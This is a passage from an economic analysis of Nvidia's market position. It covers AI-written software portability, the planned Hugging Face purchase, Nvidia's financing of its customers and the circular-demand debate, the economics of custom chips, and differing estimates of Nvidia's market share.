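The L4 is a small GPU, and every project had an experiment that fitted on a chip with 16 gigabytes of memory, so the study has little bearing on the largest models. Google's experience is more relevant to those, because the company trains its Gemini models on TPUs. Sun and colleagues report that Google's agents have converted production models to JAX 6.4 to 8 times faster than engineers could by hand.

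Chip makers are also paying for software portability. Qualcomm agreed in June 2026 to buy Modular, a start-up whose software competes with CUDA, for $3.9 billion in shares (Sweezy, 2026, *Qualcomm Acquires AI Startup Modular To Challenge NVIDIA's Dominance*). It completed the purchase in July (Hsiao, 2026, *Qualcomm completes Modular acquisition to expand AI software platform*).

### Will cheap software remove the advantage?

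Zang and colleagues used about 15 billion tokens at a cost of roughly $20,000, and their specialised agents needed about 5 million tokens for each working operation. At that rate, each operation would cost around $7, and all 900 or so in PyTorch would cost about $6,000. Even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, AMD could cover it with less than ten minutes of revenue.

The effect would be greatest where lock-in is now strongest. If AI cut the engineering costs in the earlier table by 80%, the discount the small firm needs would fall from 37% to about 7%. The hyperscaler's would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%, which would hardly change its decision.

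Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, disagrees with the conclusion. Besiroglu accepts that AI will make today's software cheap to match, but expects the best software to remain expensive, because a larger market makes each further improvement more valuable. For example, a small team with modern tools can reproduce a browser from the early 2000s with a tiny fraction of the original effort, yet Google spends far more on Chrome than anyone spent on browsers then.

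Nvidia's growth supports this part of the argument. At the October quarter's rate, customers buy about $430 billion of its data-centre products a year, so software that runs 1% faster is worth around $4.3 billion to them, up from about $2 billion a year earlier. Someone will find it worthwhile to spend heavily on engineers or AI agents to get that 1%.

Besiroglu also doubts that access to the same AI model puts competitors on an equal footing. Results also depend on how much computing a company uses for the search, and on its systems for guiding the model and testing its output. AMD's experiment supports this. AMD's specialised agent and Claude Code both used Claude Opus 4.6, but the agent made the HIP kernels 9.0 times as fast, compared with 6.1 times for Claude Code. The better system was AMD's, so this kind of advantage can also help Nvidia's rivals.

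Besiroglu's argument is more convincing about spending than about who will win. Google runs so many TPUs that it also has a strong reason to pursue each 1% improvement. AMD has a weaker reason because fewer customers would benefit, so by Besiroglu's reasoning Nvidia is better protected against AMD than against Google.

Many customers also don't need the best software. Suppose a rival chip costs 40% less than an equally powerful Nvidia chip, and AI-written software gets 78% as much speed out of it. The customer still gets 30% more computing per dollar. If the software got only 50% as much speed, the customer would get 17% less. A software lead has to be large to outweigh a large price difference, and Nvidia's gross margin of about 75% leaves rivals plenty of room to charge less.

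Besiroglu is not optimistic about Nvidia's long-term position. Its biggest customers are all trying to build substitutes, fast technical change tends to erode any advantage, and Nvidia has had trouble adopting new methods such as CoWoS-L, a form of advanced packaging. Besiroglu claims only that automating programming isn't a sufficient reason to expect Nvidia to lose.

In the earlier formula for market share, easier switching raises ε, which measures how sharply customers respond to differences in value. Nvidia would then gain more customers when its chips offer better value and lose more when they don't. AI-written software could therefore strengthen the profit loop while making Nvidia's position less secure.

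### The agreement to buy Hugging Face

Nvidia is also using its profits to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share and download AI models and data. It agreed on 3 September 2026 to pay $12.93 billion for the company. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) says that more than 18 million people use the site and that it holds over 3 million models. Nvidia was already an investor in the company and the largest contributor of open models to the site.

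About $11.9 billion of the price will go to Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion to an employee retention programme, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). As of 4 December, Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve.

Huang promises that Hugging Face will stay open to models from every developer, work without Nvidia's chips, and keep supporting other companies' accelerators. The US Justice Department is nevertheless asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" or harm its rivals, as Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

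Ownership would add little to the range of software on CUDA, since most models on the site already run on Nvidia's GPUs, but it could help Nvidia indirectly. Nvidia's engineers could use download figures to see which models are becoming popular and tune kernels for them sooner. Hugging Face also maintains Transformers, a widely used library for loading and running models. If its staff worked on Nvidia's new features first, models would tend to run best on Nvidia's chips on the day of release. Outsiders could easily see if the site dropped support for AMD, but they would find it much harder to tell if it was deliberately delaying that support by a few weeks.

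The purchase could also pay off without such favouritism if it led more companies to run their own open models, since many of them would use Nvidia's chips. At present sales and margins, a 1% rise in data-centre revenue would bring Nvidia about $3.2 billion a year in gross profit, which would cover the purchase price in four years. Nvidia earned that price in operating income in about 15 days of the October quarter.

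## From profit to demand: financing the customers

Nvidia is buying all of Hugging Face, but it usually takes only a minority stake in companies that use its chips. On 26 July 2026 it held $99 billion of shares in other companies, up from about $7 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia now holds $99bn in shares*. About $42 billion of the increase came from shares Nvidia bought with cash in the first half of fiscal 2027. The rest came from purchases in the previous six months and from rising share prices.

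Financing customers is the most direct form of the profit loop, since Nvidia uses its profit to fund a customer, which then orders its chips. But this adds to Nvidia's profit only if the customer would not have placed the order otherwise.

### How a seller finances its buyers

Buying shares in a customer gives it money it never has to repay and can also make its borrowing cheaper. Fortune (2025) noted that Nvidia's stakes helped OpenAI and CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, raise debt for data centres at potentially much lower interest rates.

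With a guarantee, Nvidia promises to pay a customer's debt or rent if the customer can't. Nvidia needs no cash upfront, because the lender relies on its credit. If a guarantee cuts the interest rate on $10 billion of debt from 9% to 6%, the customer saves $300 million a year. A long lease signed by a creditworthy company works similarly, since the developer can borrow against the promised rent to build the data centre.

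Nvidia can also promise to rent back capacity that a customer fails to sell. In September 2025 it made CoreWeave such a promise, covering $6.3 billion of computing capacity. *Nvidia looked invincible. Now it's showing cracks* (Tully, 2025) quotes an analyst who compared the promise to co-signing a loan.

A residual value guarantee covers the chips themselves. Suppose Nvidia guarantees that a $40,000 chip will still be worth $12,000 after four years. If computing per dollar keeps improving by 41% a year, a new chip with the same computing power would cost about $10,000 by then. Unless chips were scarce, nobody would pay $12,000 for the old one, and Nvidia would owe at least $2,000. Faster improvement in its new chips would increase the amount it owed on the old ones.

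### Announced, agreed and paid

Nvidia's dealings with OpenAI show that announced investments can differ greatly from actual payments. In September 2025, the two companies signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion. By February 2026, Huang was calling that figure "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). The table lists the main deals.

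| Deal | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shares, 2025 plan | Up to $100bn | Letter of intent, not binding |
| OpenAI shares, February 2026 | $30bn | Agreed in a funding round |
| Guarantee for an OpenAI data centre | Up to $250bn | Under discussion in summer 2026 |
| Financing for OpenAI's chip purchases | $350bn | Under discussion in July 2026 |
| Anthropic shares, November 2025 | Up to $10bn | Agreed |
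| CoreWeave shares | $250m in 2025, $2bn in January 2026 | Paid |
| CoreWeave's unsold capacity | Up to $6.3bn | Signed; Nvidia pays only if capacity goes unsold |
| Partnership with SK Group | Over $500bn | Announced in July 2026 |
| Financing platforms with investment firms | Over $500bn | Announced in August 2026 |

Nvidia had put nearly $50 billion into AI labs by August, so it had probably paid out most of the $40 billion meant for OpenAI and Anthropic. It had promised to invest a further $25 billion.

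The last two rows involve a lot of money from outside Nvidia. Roytburg (2026) reports that the financing platforms, set up with Apollo, BlackRock, KKR and other firms, will draw mainly on outside investors and limit Nvidia's own risk.

The figure of more than $750 billion that Axios credited to PitchBook should be read with similar care. A few weeks earlier, Axios' *Why Nvidia bankrolls its rivals* (2026) had credited the same figure to Bloomberg, described the deals as proposed, and said that only part of the money would be Nvidia's own capital at risk. 凤凰网's *英伟达7500亿美元AI交易引争议，“循环融资”风险再受关注* (2026) lists two deals that add up to this amount, the SK Group partnership of over $500 billion and the possible OpenAI guarantee of up to $250 billion. If PitchBook counted the same deals, its figure combines a newly announced partnership with a guarantee that Nvidia had not yet given.

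Even the SK figure may include a lot besides customer financing. According to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record*, SK Group owns the memory maker SK hynix, and the partners plan to build more than two gigawatts of data centres. At Huang's estimate of $60 billion per gigawatt, two gigawatts would cost $120 billion. Some of the rest of the SK figure may well be memory that Nvidia itself is buying.

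Nvidia's reported commitments are a better guide to what it could owe. Shilov reports a total of $540 billion for October, of which about $150 billion is for customers. The proposed OpenAI guarantee alone is larger than that customer portion, so the total evidently doesn't include the full guarantee.

### What a stake really costs

Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a company that spends it all on Nvidia chips. At a gross margin of 75%, the chips cost $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia gets the $10 billion back as revenue, so before tax it spends a net $2.5 billion in cash for a $10 billion stake, and would still make a profit if the stake lost 70% of its value.

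But if the customer would have bought the same chips with someone else's money, Nvidia would have earned the $7.5 billion of gross profit anyway. The stake then costs Nvidia the full $10 billion, as it would any other investor.

Most real cases probably lie between these two, and some may lie outside them, because Nvidia's money can attract lenders. Tully reports that under the original OpenAI plan, OpenAI would have raised $40 billion itself for each $10 billion from Nvidia, and about $30 billion of the combined $50 billion would have paid for Nvidia chips.

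| Effect of a $10bn investment | Extra chip sales | Extra gross profit | Net cash cost of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer would have bought everything anyway | $0 | $0 | $10bn |
| Half the purchases are extra | $5bn | $3.75bn | $6.25bn |
| All the purchases are extra | $10bn | $7.5bn | $2.5bn |
| Investment also unlocks loans, as in the OpenAI plan | $30bn | $22.5bn | A gain of $12.5bn |

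The bottom row assumes that OpenAI would have bought none of those chips without Nvidia's financing. That is hard to believe of a company able to raise $40 billion for each stage.

An investment might also just bring an order forward. If a customer buys $10 billion of chips this year instead of next year, Nvidia gets its $7.5 billion of gross profit a year early. At an interest rate of 10%, that is worth about $0.7 billion, so the stake still costs about $9.3 billion. The early order moves $10 billion of sales from next year to this year, which can make growth look stronger before it slows.

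Nvidia's accounts look much the same in all of these cases. Nvidia records the shares as an asset, and any later loss on them reduces net income but not operating income. Operating income therefore includes the profit on the chips but leaves out the cost of winning the order this way.

### Extra demand in a shortage

During the present shortage, Nvidia can sell almost every chip it makes, so an extra order from OpenAI mostly means fewer chips for other customers. Nvidia's sales hardly change, so the top row of the table is the most realistic.

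During a shortage, financing chip buyers can't immediately increase the number of chips Nvidia sells, but it could still help in two ways. More bidders for the same chips make it easier for Nvidia to raise prices, as it plans to do in 2027. Orders for later years also give suppliers a reason to build new production lines, so some of today's financing may lead to extra sales in 2028 or 2029.

Financing affects who gets the chips. Tully describes Nvidia's relationships with OpenAI and CoreWeave as an attempt to create large buyers other than the hyperscalers, whose bargaining power and in-house chip designs Nvidia most fears. Nvidia's data-centre sales to customers other than hyperscalers rose 195%, which is consistent with this aim. But the investments may not have caused the increase, since many of those customers had other sources of money.

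### The argument about circular demand

Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Global Securities, told Tully that "Nvidia is buying demand here". Lisa Shalett of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management worried more about the customers' debt, because the companies Nvidia supports are getting weaker and its help lets them borrow more.

Nvidia's purchases of shares in other companies could have funded at most roughly 24% of its revenue in the first half of fiscal 2027. It spent $42.4 billion on those shares and had revenue of about $178 billion, so reaching 24% would have required every dollar to come straight back as an order for chips. The real proportion was surely lower, though guarantees and the loans they support could add to it.

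Huang has called the charge of circular financing "ridiculous", and in January he argued that Nvidia had supplied only a small part of the money CoreWeave would eventually need. This is a good answer to the critics, but it also weakens the case for a flywheel, because if Nvidia's contribution is too small to matter, CoreWeave could probably have bought most of the chips without it. But if CoreWeave could not have raised the rest without Nvidia's backing, its orders do depend on Nvidia.

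Axios reports that Huang also told CNBC in August that the investments would bring "tremendous returns" and that "the risk is low". Share prices had supported the claim about returns until then. The claim about risk is harder to accept, because the shares and the guarantees depend on the same demand for AI as chip sales. If demand falls, Nvidia sells fewer chips, its shares lose value and customers' lenders ask it to pay, at about the same time.

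The earlier example gives a rough idea of how large such a loss could be. In that example, Nvidia sells 30% fewer chips than planned in fiscal 2028 and generates $268 billion in cash before tax instead of the planned $490 billion. If it also had to pay a third of its $150 billion in customer commitments, it would have $218 billion left. If it had guaranteed another $250 billion for OpenAI and had to pay a third of that too, it would have $135 billion. Nvidia could survive this, but it would have much less to invest just when its customers most needed support, and chip sales could fall further.

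Credit markets reacted somewhat to the risk. Stan reports that on 27 July the annual cost of insuring Nvidia's five-year debt against default rose to a record 0.82% of the amount insured. If bondholders would recover 40% in a default, that price implies a roughly 1.4% chance of default each year, which is still low.

### What central banks have said

The Federal Reserve examined the financing of data centres in its November 2026 report on financial stability. According to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the Fed found that seven companies, including Nvidia, had over $3 trillion of obligations beyond their ordinary debt. More than $1 trillion was leases that had not yet started, and over $2 trillion was take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. Take-or-pay contracts include promises to suppliers, so customer financing makes up only part of the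 total. The Fed warned against comparing these amounts directly with debt.

According to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, the Fed found that GPU makers often guarantee the resale value of chips that smaller companies use as security for loans. They frequently own shares in the borrowers too, which the Fed described as a "circular financing" dynamic. In a downturn, GPU makers could lose far more than the liabilities shown on their balance sheets. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, added that investors may sell more heavily in a panic because they can't tell who carries the risk.

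Other authorities have been less specific. According to SiliconANGLE's *Bank of England governor warns of AI-related financial system risks*, Andrew Bailey pointed to the role of debt in circular AI deals in a letter to G20 finance ministers. Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden cited the Bank's finding that large technology companies had so far paid for most AI infrastructure from cash flow and equity, but that borrowing was rising quickly, some of it in complex new forms.

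Part of the disagreement is over how well chips serve as security for loans. Huang told CNBC that chips have become "an investable asset class" because they are long-lived and produce revenue, SiliconANGLE reports. That is true of older GPUs while computing is scarce, but after a few more generations of chips, and without a shortage, a lender that repossessed thousands of GPUs at once might recover very little.

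### The accounting inquiry

In November 2026 several news organisations reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates company disclosures, was investigating Nvidia's accounting. People briefed on the confidential inquiry told the New York Times that it was at an early stage (*Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The inquiry could end without charges. It is still unclear which accounting issues the SEC is examining (Tangermann, *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for "Accounting Issues"*, 2026, citing Reuters).

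In 2025, Nvidia began reporting sales by country according to the location of the customer's headquarters instead of its billing address, which removed Singapore from the breakdown. Nobody has established that the inquiry concerns this change, and these reports do not link the inquiry to customer financing, so it is not evidence that Nvidia's deals with its customers are improper. However, Nvidia has said it will be more selective about AI financing, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026).

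### Lucent and Nortel

The best-known warning about customer financing comes from the telecoms boom. Lucent and Nortel, two North American makers of network equipment, lent new telephone and internet companies money to buy that equipment. In 1998, Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one of these customers, a wireless company called Winstar, which went bankrupt in April 2001.

| | Lucent, fiscal 2000 | Nvidia, fiscal 2027 |
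|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | About $34bn | About $424bn, including forecast |
| Commitments to customers | Up to $8.1bn | About $150bn |
| Commitments as a share of sales | 24% | 35% |
| Commitments compared with operating income | Well over a year's worth | About half a year's worth |

Nvidia's commitments are larger than Lucent's relative to sales, even excluding the shares Nvidia already owns, but much smaller relative to profit. Lucent's sales fell to about $12 billion in fiscal 2002, and over two years it set aside roughly $3.5 billion for customers' bad debts. The lost sales did far more damage than the loans. Nortel had promised its customers less financing, a little over a tenth of its annual sales, yet its sales fell from about $30 billion in 2000 to about $11 billion in 2002.

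Tully distinguishes Nvidia's deals from the telecom deals because the telecom companies were borrowing to buy equipment that piled up unused, but also warns that lavish financing could push AI computing capacity far beyond demand. The form of financing differs too. Lucent mostly made loans, which a struggling customer had to repay, while Nvidia has mostly bought shares, which can't push a customer into default. But shareholders are paid last when a company fails. Nvidia's guarantees carry more of the risk that Lucent's loans did, and GPUs lose value faster than optical fibre, which stayed useful long after its first owners went bankrupt.

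### More buyers, earlier orders or fewer defections

The earlier formula for loop gain gives a rough idea of how strong this channel could be. Nvidia spent about 36% of its operating income on shares in other companies in the first half of fiscal 2027. If it always spent that proportion and every dollar invested brought in one extra dollar of chip sales, a 1% rise in profit would lead to a further 0.27% rise. If every dollar brought in three, as in the OpenAI plan, the further rise would be 0.81%. Both figures are much higher than the 0.04% estimated for research. But the shortage currently pushes the figure towards zero, and some of the companies Nvidia invests in buy few chips or none.

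Financing also does little to stop customers from leaving. OpenAI bought only Nvidia chips in 2025, but by August 2026 it had released its own inference chip, while still relying on Nvidia for training. Google can match Nvidia's offers, and has guaranteed Anthropic's rent at five data-centre sites to support the equivalent of a $35 billion loan. AMD can't spend as much, so Nvidia's money is more likely to keep business away from AMD than from Google.

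For now, Nvidia's financing mainly helps labs and smaller cloud companies get chips that hyperscalers would otherwise have bought, and it brings some future orders forward. It could enlarge the market once supply improves, if the labs earn enough from their extra computing power to keep buying without help. If they don't, Nvidia would have to keep lending or investing to maintain its sales when its own profits were under the most pressure.

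## How customers, rivals and regulators respond to the leader's profits

Nvidia has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, yet OpenAI now plans to buy Google's chips too, as Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* in October. A customer's main reason to look elsewhere is price, and financing the customer does not remove it. Nvidia's gross margin is 75%, so a large buyer can save money by designing its own chip, and a rival can charge less than Nvidia and still earn a good profit.

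Nvidia's profits have attracted many competitors. 夏 (2026), in *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻*, cites a Jon Peddie Research count of about 150 companies working on more than 200 AI chip designs, and puts Nvidia's margin about 20 percentage points above its closest competitor's. Hyperscalers would want a second source even if Nvidia charged less, because they are building data centres faster than the supply of chips is growing.

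### When making a chip costs less than buying one

Suppose a buyer spends $20 billion a year on Nvidia's chips. At a 75% gross margin, those chips cost Nvidia $5 billion to make. The buyer's own design gives 80% as much computing per dollar of production cost, so matching the same computing power takes $6.25 billion of production. A partner such as Broadcom handles the physical design and manufacturing orders at a 50% gross margin, which doubles the bill to $12.5 billion. Chip design and software cost the buyer another $2 billion a year, bringing the total to $14.5 billion, which is $5.5 billion less than buying from Nvidia.

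Before design costs, the buyer spends 62.5 cents to replace each dollar of Nvidia chips and saves 37.5 cents. Making its own chip therefore pays once it would otherwise spend more than $2 billion / 0.375, or about $5.3 billion a year, with Nvidia. In general, the break-even level is

D / [1 − (1 − m) / (q(1 − p))]

where D is the yearly cost of design, m is Nvidia's gross margin, p is the partner's, and q is the computing per production dollar of the buyer's chip relative to Nvidia's. If Nvidia's margin were 70%, the break-even level would rise to $8 billion. At 60%, a custom chip would never pay.

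The last column of the table shows how far Nvidia's margin would have to fall before each buyer had nothing to gain from its own chip.

| Yearly spending at Nvidia's prices | Cost of making its own | Saving | Nvidia margin that removes the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.3bn | $5.3bn | $0 | 75% |
| $20bn | $14.5bn | $5.5bn | 66% |
| $50bn | $33.3bn | $16.8bn | 62% |
| $100bn | $64.5bn | $35.5bn | 61% |

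Larger buyers can demand a lower price from Nvidia because they could spread the cost of designing their own chip over more units. The earlier formula left out this effect, which works against the profit loop. A growing market raises Nvidia's profit, but it also makes more customers large enough to do without Nvidia.

A buyer spending $20 billion a year can break even on its own chip even if the chip provides only 56% as much computing per production dollar as Nvidia's. If success saves $5.5 billion a year and failure wastes $2 billion, the project is worth trying when its chance of success is above 27%. Moving the software adds little to the cost at this scale.

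Real prices suggest that the example is, if anything, too cautious. Epoch AI estimates each chip's price and its computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. The last column shows the price divided by the computing power.

| Chip | Estimated price | H100 equivalents | Price per H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.5 | $17,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.5 | $14,600 |
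| AMD MI355X | $27,500 | 2.5 | $10,800 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.7 | $5,900 |
| Google TPU v7 | $11,700 | 2.3 | $5,000 |

Google pays about a third as much as a B200 customer for the same rated computing power. Epoch AI also estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make. For equal computing power, Google therefore pays its suppliers about twice what Nvidia spends on production, compared with 2.5 times in the example. These figures overstate the price gap with Nvidia, because the prices for Google and Amazon leave out their own design costs, and Nvidia's include some server parts. Even so, Broadcom's extra margin has clearly not made the TPU expensive.

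### Why Nvidia may keep its prices high

Nvidia could keep the $20 billion customer by cutting its price to $14.5 billion, but its gross profit from that customer would fall 37%, from $15 billion to $9.5 billion. If it holds the price and the customer moves a quarter of its purchases to a custom chip, Nvidia's gross profit is $11.25 billion. Holding the price is more profitable unless the customer would move more than 37% of its purchases.

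During a shortage, Nvidia has even less reason to offer a discount to keep a customer, because if one customer buys fewer chips, Nvidia can sell the rest to others at full price. Offering the same discount to every hyperscaler would have cost Nvidia about $16.5 billion in the October quarter, roughly a fifth of its operating income. A company in this position can reasonably give up some of its biggest customers' business and still increase its profit.

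A credible alternative chip can also help a customer get better terms, even if the customer hardly uses it. In 2025 OpenAI began renting TPUs through Google's cloud. According to Parekh, Nvidia reacted quickly, Nvidia and OpenAI made a new deal, and OpenAI said it had no current plans to use TPUs. The episode does not prove that OpenAI was bargaining.

### Google becomes a seller

Google's own use of TPUs has grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Google received about 780,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2025, with the computing power of roughly 800,000 H100s, more than four times that of the TPUs it received a year earlier. By the end of 2025, Google's TPUs amounted to almost 4 million H100 equivalents, with a likely range of 3.1 to 4.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Including its Nvidia chips, Google held about a quarter of the world's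 AI computing capacity.

Until recently, customers could mostly only rent Google's TPUs. In the second quarter of 2026, Google included sales of the chips to other companies in its cloud revenue for the first time, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes the chips as turning from a cloud-only service into a commercial hardware business.

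Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that by the third quarter TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to the growth of Google's cloud business. Google counts more than 100 significant TPU customers. Most presumably still rent, but Google now also sells complete systems for customers' own data centres, and has arranged for Oracle and a smaller company, Crux AI, to offer them too.

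Google has not published its revenue from TPU sales, but it cannot be close to Nvidia's. Google's whole cloud business took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter, $5.9 billion more than in the second. Even if TPU systems accounted for that entire increase, they would have added only about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its October quarter. Parekh mentions one analyst's forecast of $138 billion in TPU sales in 2028. That is a little under a fifth of the revenue Nvidia expects in its fiscal 2028, which falls mostly in calendar 2027.

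The commitments from AI labs are larger. Anthropic's filing for its share offering, as summarised by Parekh, includes $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom. Anthropic has also committed $114.5 billion to Google's cloud, though some of that may pay for things other than TPUs. It might spend a further $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU computing between 2028 and 2031. Together these come to around $400 billion, about half of the company's total computing commitments.

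Nvidia's high prices help Google sell TPUs. As long as an equivalent Nvidia chip costs around three times what Google pays for a TPU, Google can add a substantial margin and still undercut Nvidia. The sales also spread Google's design costs over more chips, which makes the next TPU cheaper for Google.

### Amazon, OpenAI, Broadcom and AMD

Amazon's Trainium chips are smaller and cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that about 575,000 Trainium2 chips shipped in the third quarter of 2025, equal to nearly 390,000 H100s in computing power. It is fairly confident that Amazon received more than 2 million over 2024 and 2025. Like Google, Amazon has begun to sell its chips to others. Meta and Microsoft also design accelerators, but Epoch AI says they produce far fewer.

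OpenAI developed its inference chip, called Jalapeno, with Broadcom and expects to install it in data centres late in 2026. OpenAI may let other companies use the chip. Anthropic has disclosed less about its own plans, but 夏 reports that it has approached SK hynix about memory for a future accelerator.

Neither lab is about to stop buying Nvidia's chips. In August, Huang wrote that OpenAI had committed to spending roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030, which is about $135 billion a year, or nearly a third of Nvidia's current annualised data-centre sales. Nvidia also agreed that month to provide more than $100 billion in credit support for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, which will use only Nvidia's chips. OpenAI can still buy other chips for its other data centres, and it has since advertised for an engineer to lead work on training and running its best models on TPUs.

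Broadcom earns money from several of these programmes. 夏 reports that its sales of custom AI chips and related products are expected to reach $56 billion this year, compared with about $390 billion that Nvidia should take in from data centres in fiscal 2027. This comparison understates how much business Nvidia misses out on, because at the prices in the table above, $56 billion of TPUs would provide as much computing power as about $160 billion of B200s. The business Nvidia actually loses is smaller than $160 billion, since some of Broadcom's sales are networking equipment and some buyers would never have paid Nvidia's price.

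AMD sells GPUs to anyone, as Nvidia does, and depends on a few large buyers. Epoch AI cites estimates that Meta and Microsoft bought most of AMD's AI GPUs in 2024. AMD's data-centre revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice that of a year earlier. In the third quarter it was about $8.5 billion, up 97% from a year earlier. Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which had been twelve times as large as AMD's, rose 110% over almost the same period. AMD's figure includes ordinary server processors, so its AI chip revenue may have grown faster than the total.

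AMD's chips were already winning over customers before November's leadership crisis at Nvidia, according to The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*, which expected the crisis to reinforce the trend. But Huang resigned on 12 November and was chief executive again by 23 November, so any extra boost to AMD may be brief.

### Why estimates of Nvidia's share differ

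夏 gives Nvidia about 90% of the market for AI accelerators. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google, and the chips they are betting* (2026) gives it about three-fifths of AI computing power. Both figures can be right, because Nvidia's share depends on what is measured. The table applies different measures to Epoch AI's estimates for the third quarter of 2025.

| Nvidia's share of | Chips sold on the open market | All chips, including Google's and Amazon's |
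|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 77% | 38% |
| Computing power | 88% | 61% |
| Spending | 87% | 77% |

Nvidia has close to 90% of the open market, which here means Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and excludes custom chips, whether measured by spending or computing power. Including custom chips lowers its share of computing power to about 60%. Its share of spending falls less because TPUs and Trainium chips are cheap. Nvidia's share is lowest, at 38%, when measured by number of chips, but that measure is not very informative because one B300 does almost four times as much arithmetic as one Trainium2.

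Nvidia's market share is a better guide to how far profits can reinforce its lead when custom chips are counted, because a TPU inside Google replaces a chip that Google might otherwise buy from Nvidia. The 90% figure, which covers only the open market, will also become harder to interpret. Each TPU that Google sells to an outside customer counts towards that market, so Nvidia's share of it could fall sharply even if data centres install the same mix of chips as before.

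The trend over time is surprisingly flat. These are shares of the computing power shipped in each quarter, rounded to the nearest point.

| | Early 2024 | Mid-2024 | Early 2025 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 62% | 61% | 63% | 61% |
| Google | 13% | 13% | 16% | 20% |
| Amazon | 14% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| AMD | 6% | 12% | 6% | 5% |
| Huawei | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Total, in H100 equivalents | 0.9m | 1.4m | 2.7m | 3.9m |

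(Early means the first quarter and mid means the third.)

Nvidia shipped four times as much computing power at the end of this period as at the start, and its profits grew enormously, but its share stayed between 60% and 65% in every quarter. If extra profit quickly raised market share, Nvidia's share should have risen. Nvidia might have lost share without its spending, and Google was spending heavily too. But Google gained share mainly from Amazon and AMD, whose combined share fell from 20% to 15%, and hardly any from Nvidia.

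Epoch AI's estimates are so rough that a rise or fall of three or four points in Nvidia's share is almost no evidence of a real change. Epoch AI is most confident about its figures for Nvidia and least confident about those for Trainium. Nvidia's share in the third quarter of 2025 was 51% if Epoch AI has underestimated all of Nvidia's rivals by a factor of 1.5, and 70% if it has overestimated them by the same factor. Errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction, but the estimates are still uncertain, including the 65.5% reported for the end of 2025.

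There is also evidence that Nvidia has gained ground in places. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, reported in June that its dominance was spreading from training to inference, the work on which many custom chips and start-ups concentrate. Nvidia has spent money to address this weakness, acquiring technology and staff in December 2025 from Groq, an inference start-up, and it now sells the Groq 3 LPX system. Its profits let it buy a technical advance without waiting for its own researchers to develop one.

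### A market with few buyers

The five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so their decisions affect Nvidia much more than those of thousands of small customers. Any of them could easily pass the $5.3 billion threshold in the earlier example. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers were $60.1 billion in the October quarter. At that rate, five companies buying equal amounts would each spend about $48 billion a year.

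However, Google is the only one of the five that relies mainly on its own chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia supplied most of the computing power that each of the other four had acquired by the end of 2025. This is partly because they rent GPUs to customers who want Nvidia's software. Custom chips also take years to develop, and many of the chips these companies own predate the first successful custom ones.

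Nvidia depends on hyperscalers less than it used to. The growth rates given earlier imply that they bought about 69% of its data-centre products in the October quarter of 2025 and 56% a year later. If all of them now moved 25% of their purchases to other chips, Nvidia would lose $15 billion of revenue per quarter. Its other customers, which nearly tripled their purchases in the past year, would have to buy about a third more to make up for it.

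The new customers may not make Nvidia much safer, though. OpenAI's commitment is so large that Nvidia could come to depend on it as much as on a hyperscaler, but a hyperscaler can pay its bills from other businesses. Nvidia has reduced the risk of losing rich customers by taking on the risk that less wealthy ones will run out of money.

### The same factories make the substitutes

A buyer can save money with its own chip only if someone can manufacture it, and Google's TPUs compete with Nvidia's chips for capacity at TSMC. Morgan Stanley expected Broadcom to get 15% of packaging capacity in 2026. To double its output that year, Broadcom would need another 15%, which is more than AMD's whole allocation.

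Nvidia's stable market share may therefore reflect what the factories had agreed to make more than what customers preferred. If the shortage ends, customers will be freer to choose, and market shares could rise or fall faster.

Capacity does go to whoever values it most, at least in part, and here Google is a much stronger competitor than AMD. Epoch AI's figures allow a rough comparison of how much more each could pay for the capacity to make one large chip before it stopped being worthwhile:

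- Nvidia earns a gross profit of at most about $30,000 on a B200.
- Google would pay Nvidia about $34,000 for the computing power of one TPU v7, which costs it $11,700, so it saves around $22,000.
- AMD earns about $15,000 on an MI355X, if its company-wide gross margin of 54% applies to the chip.

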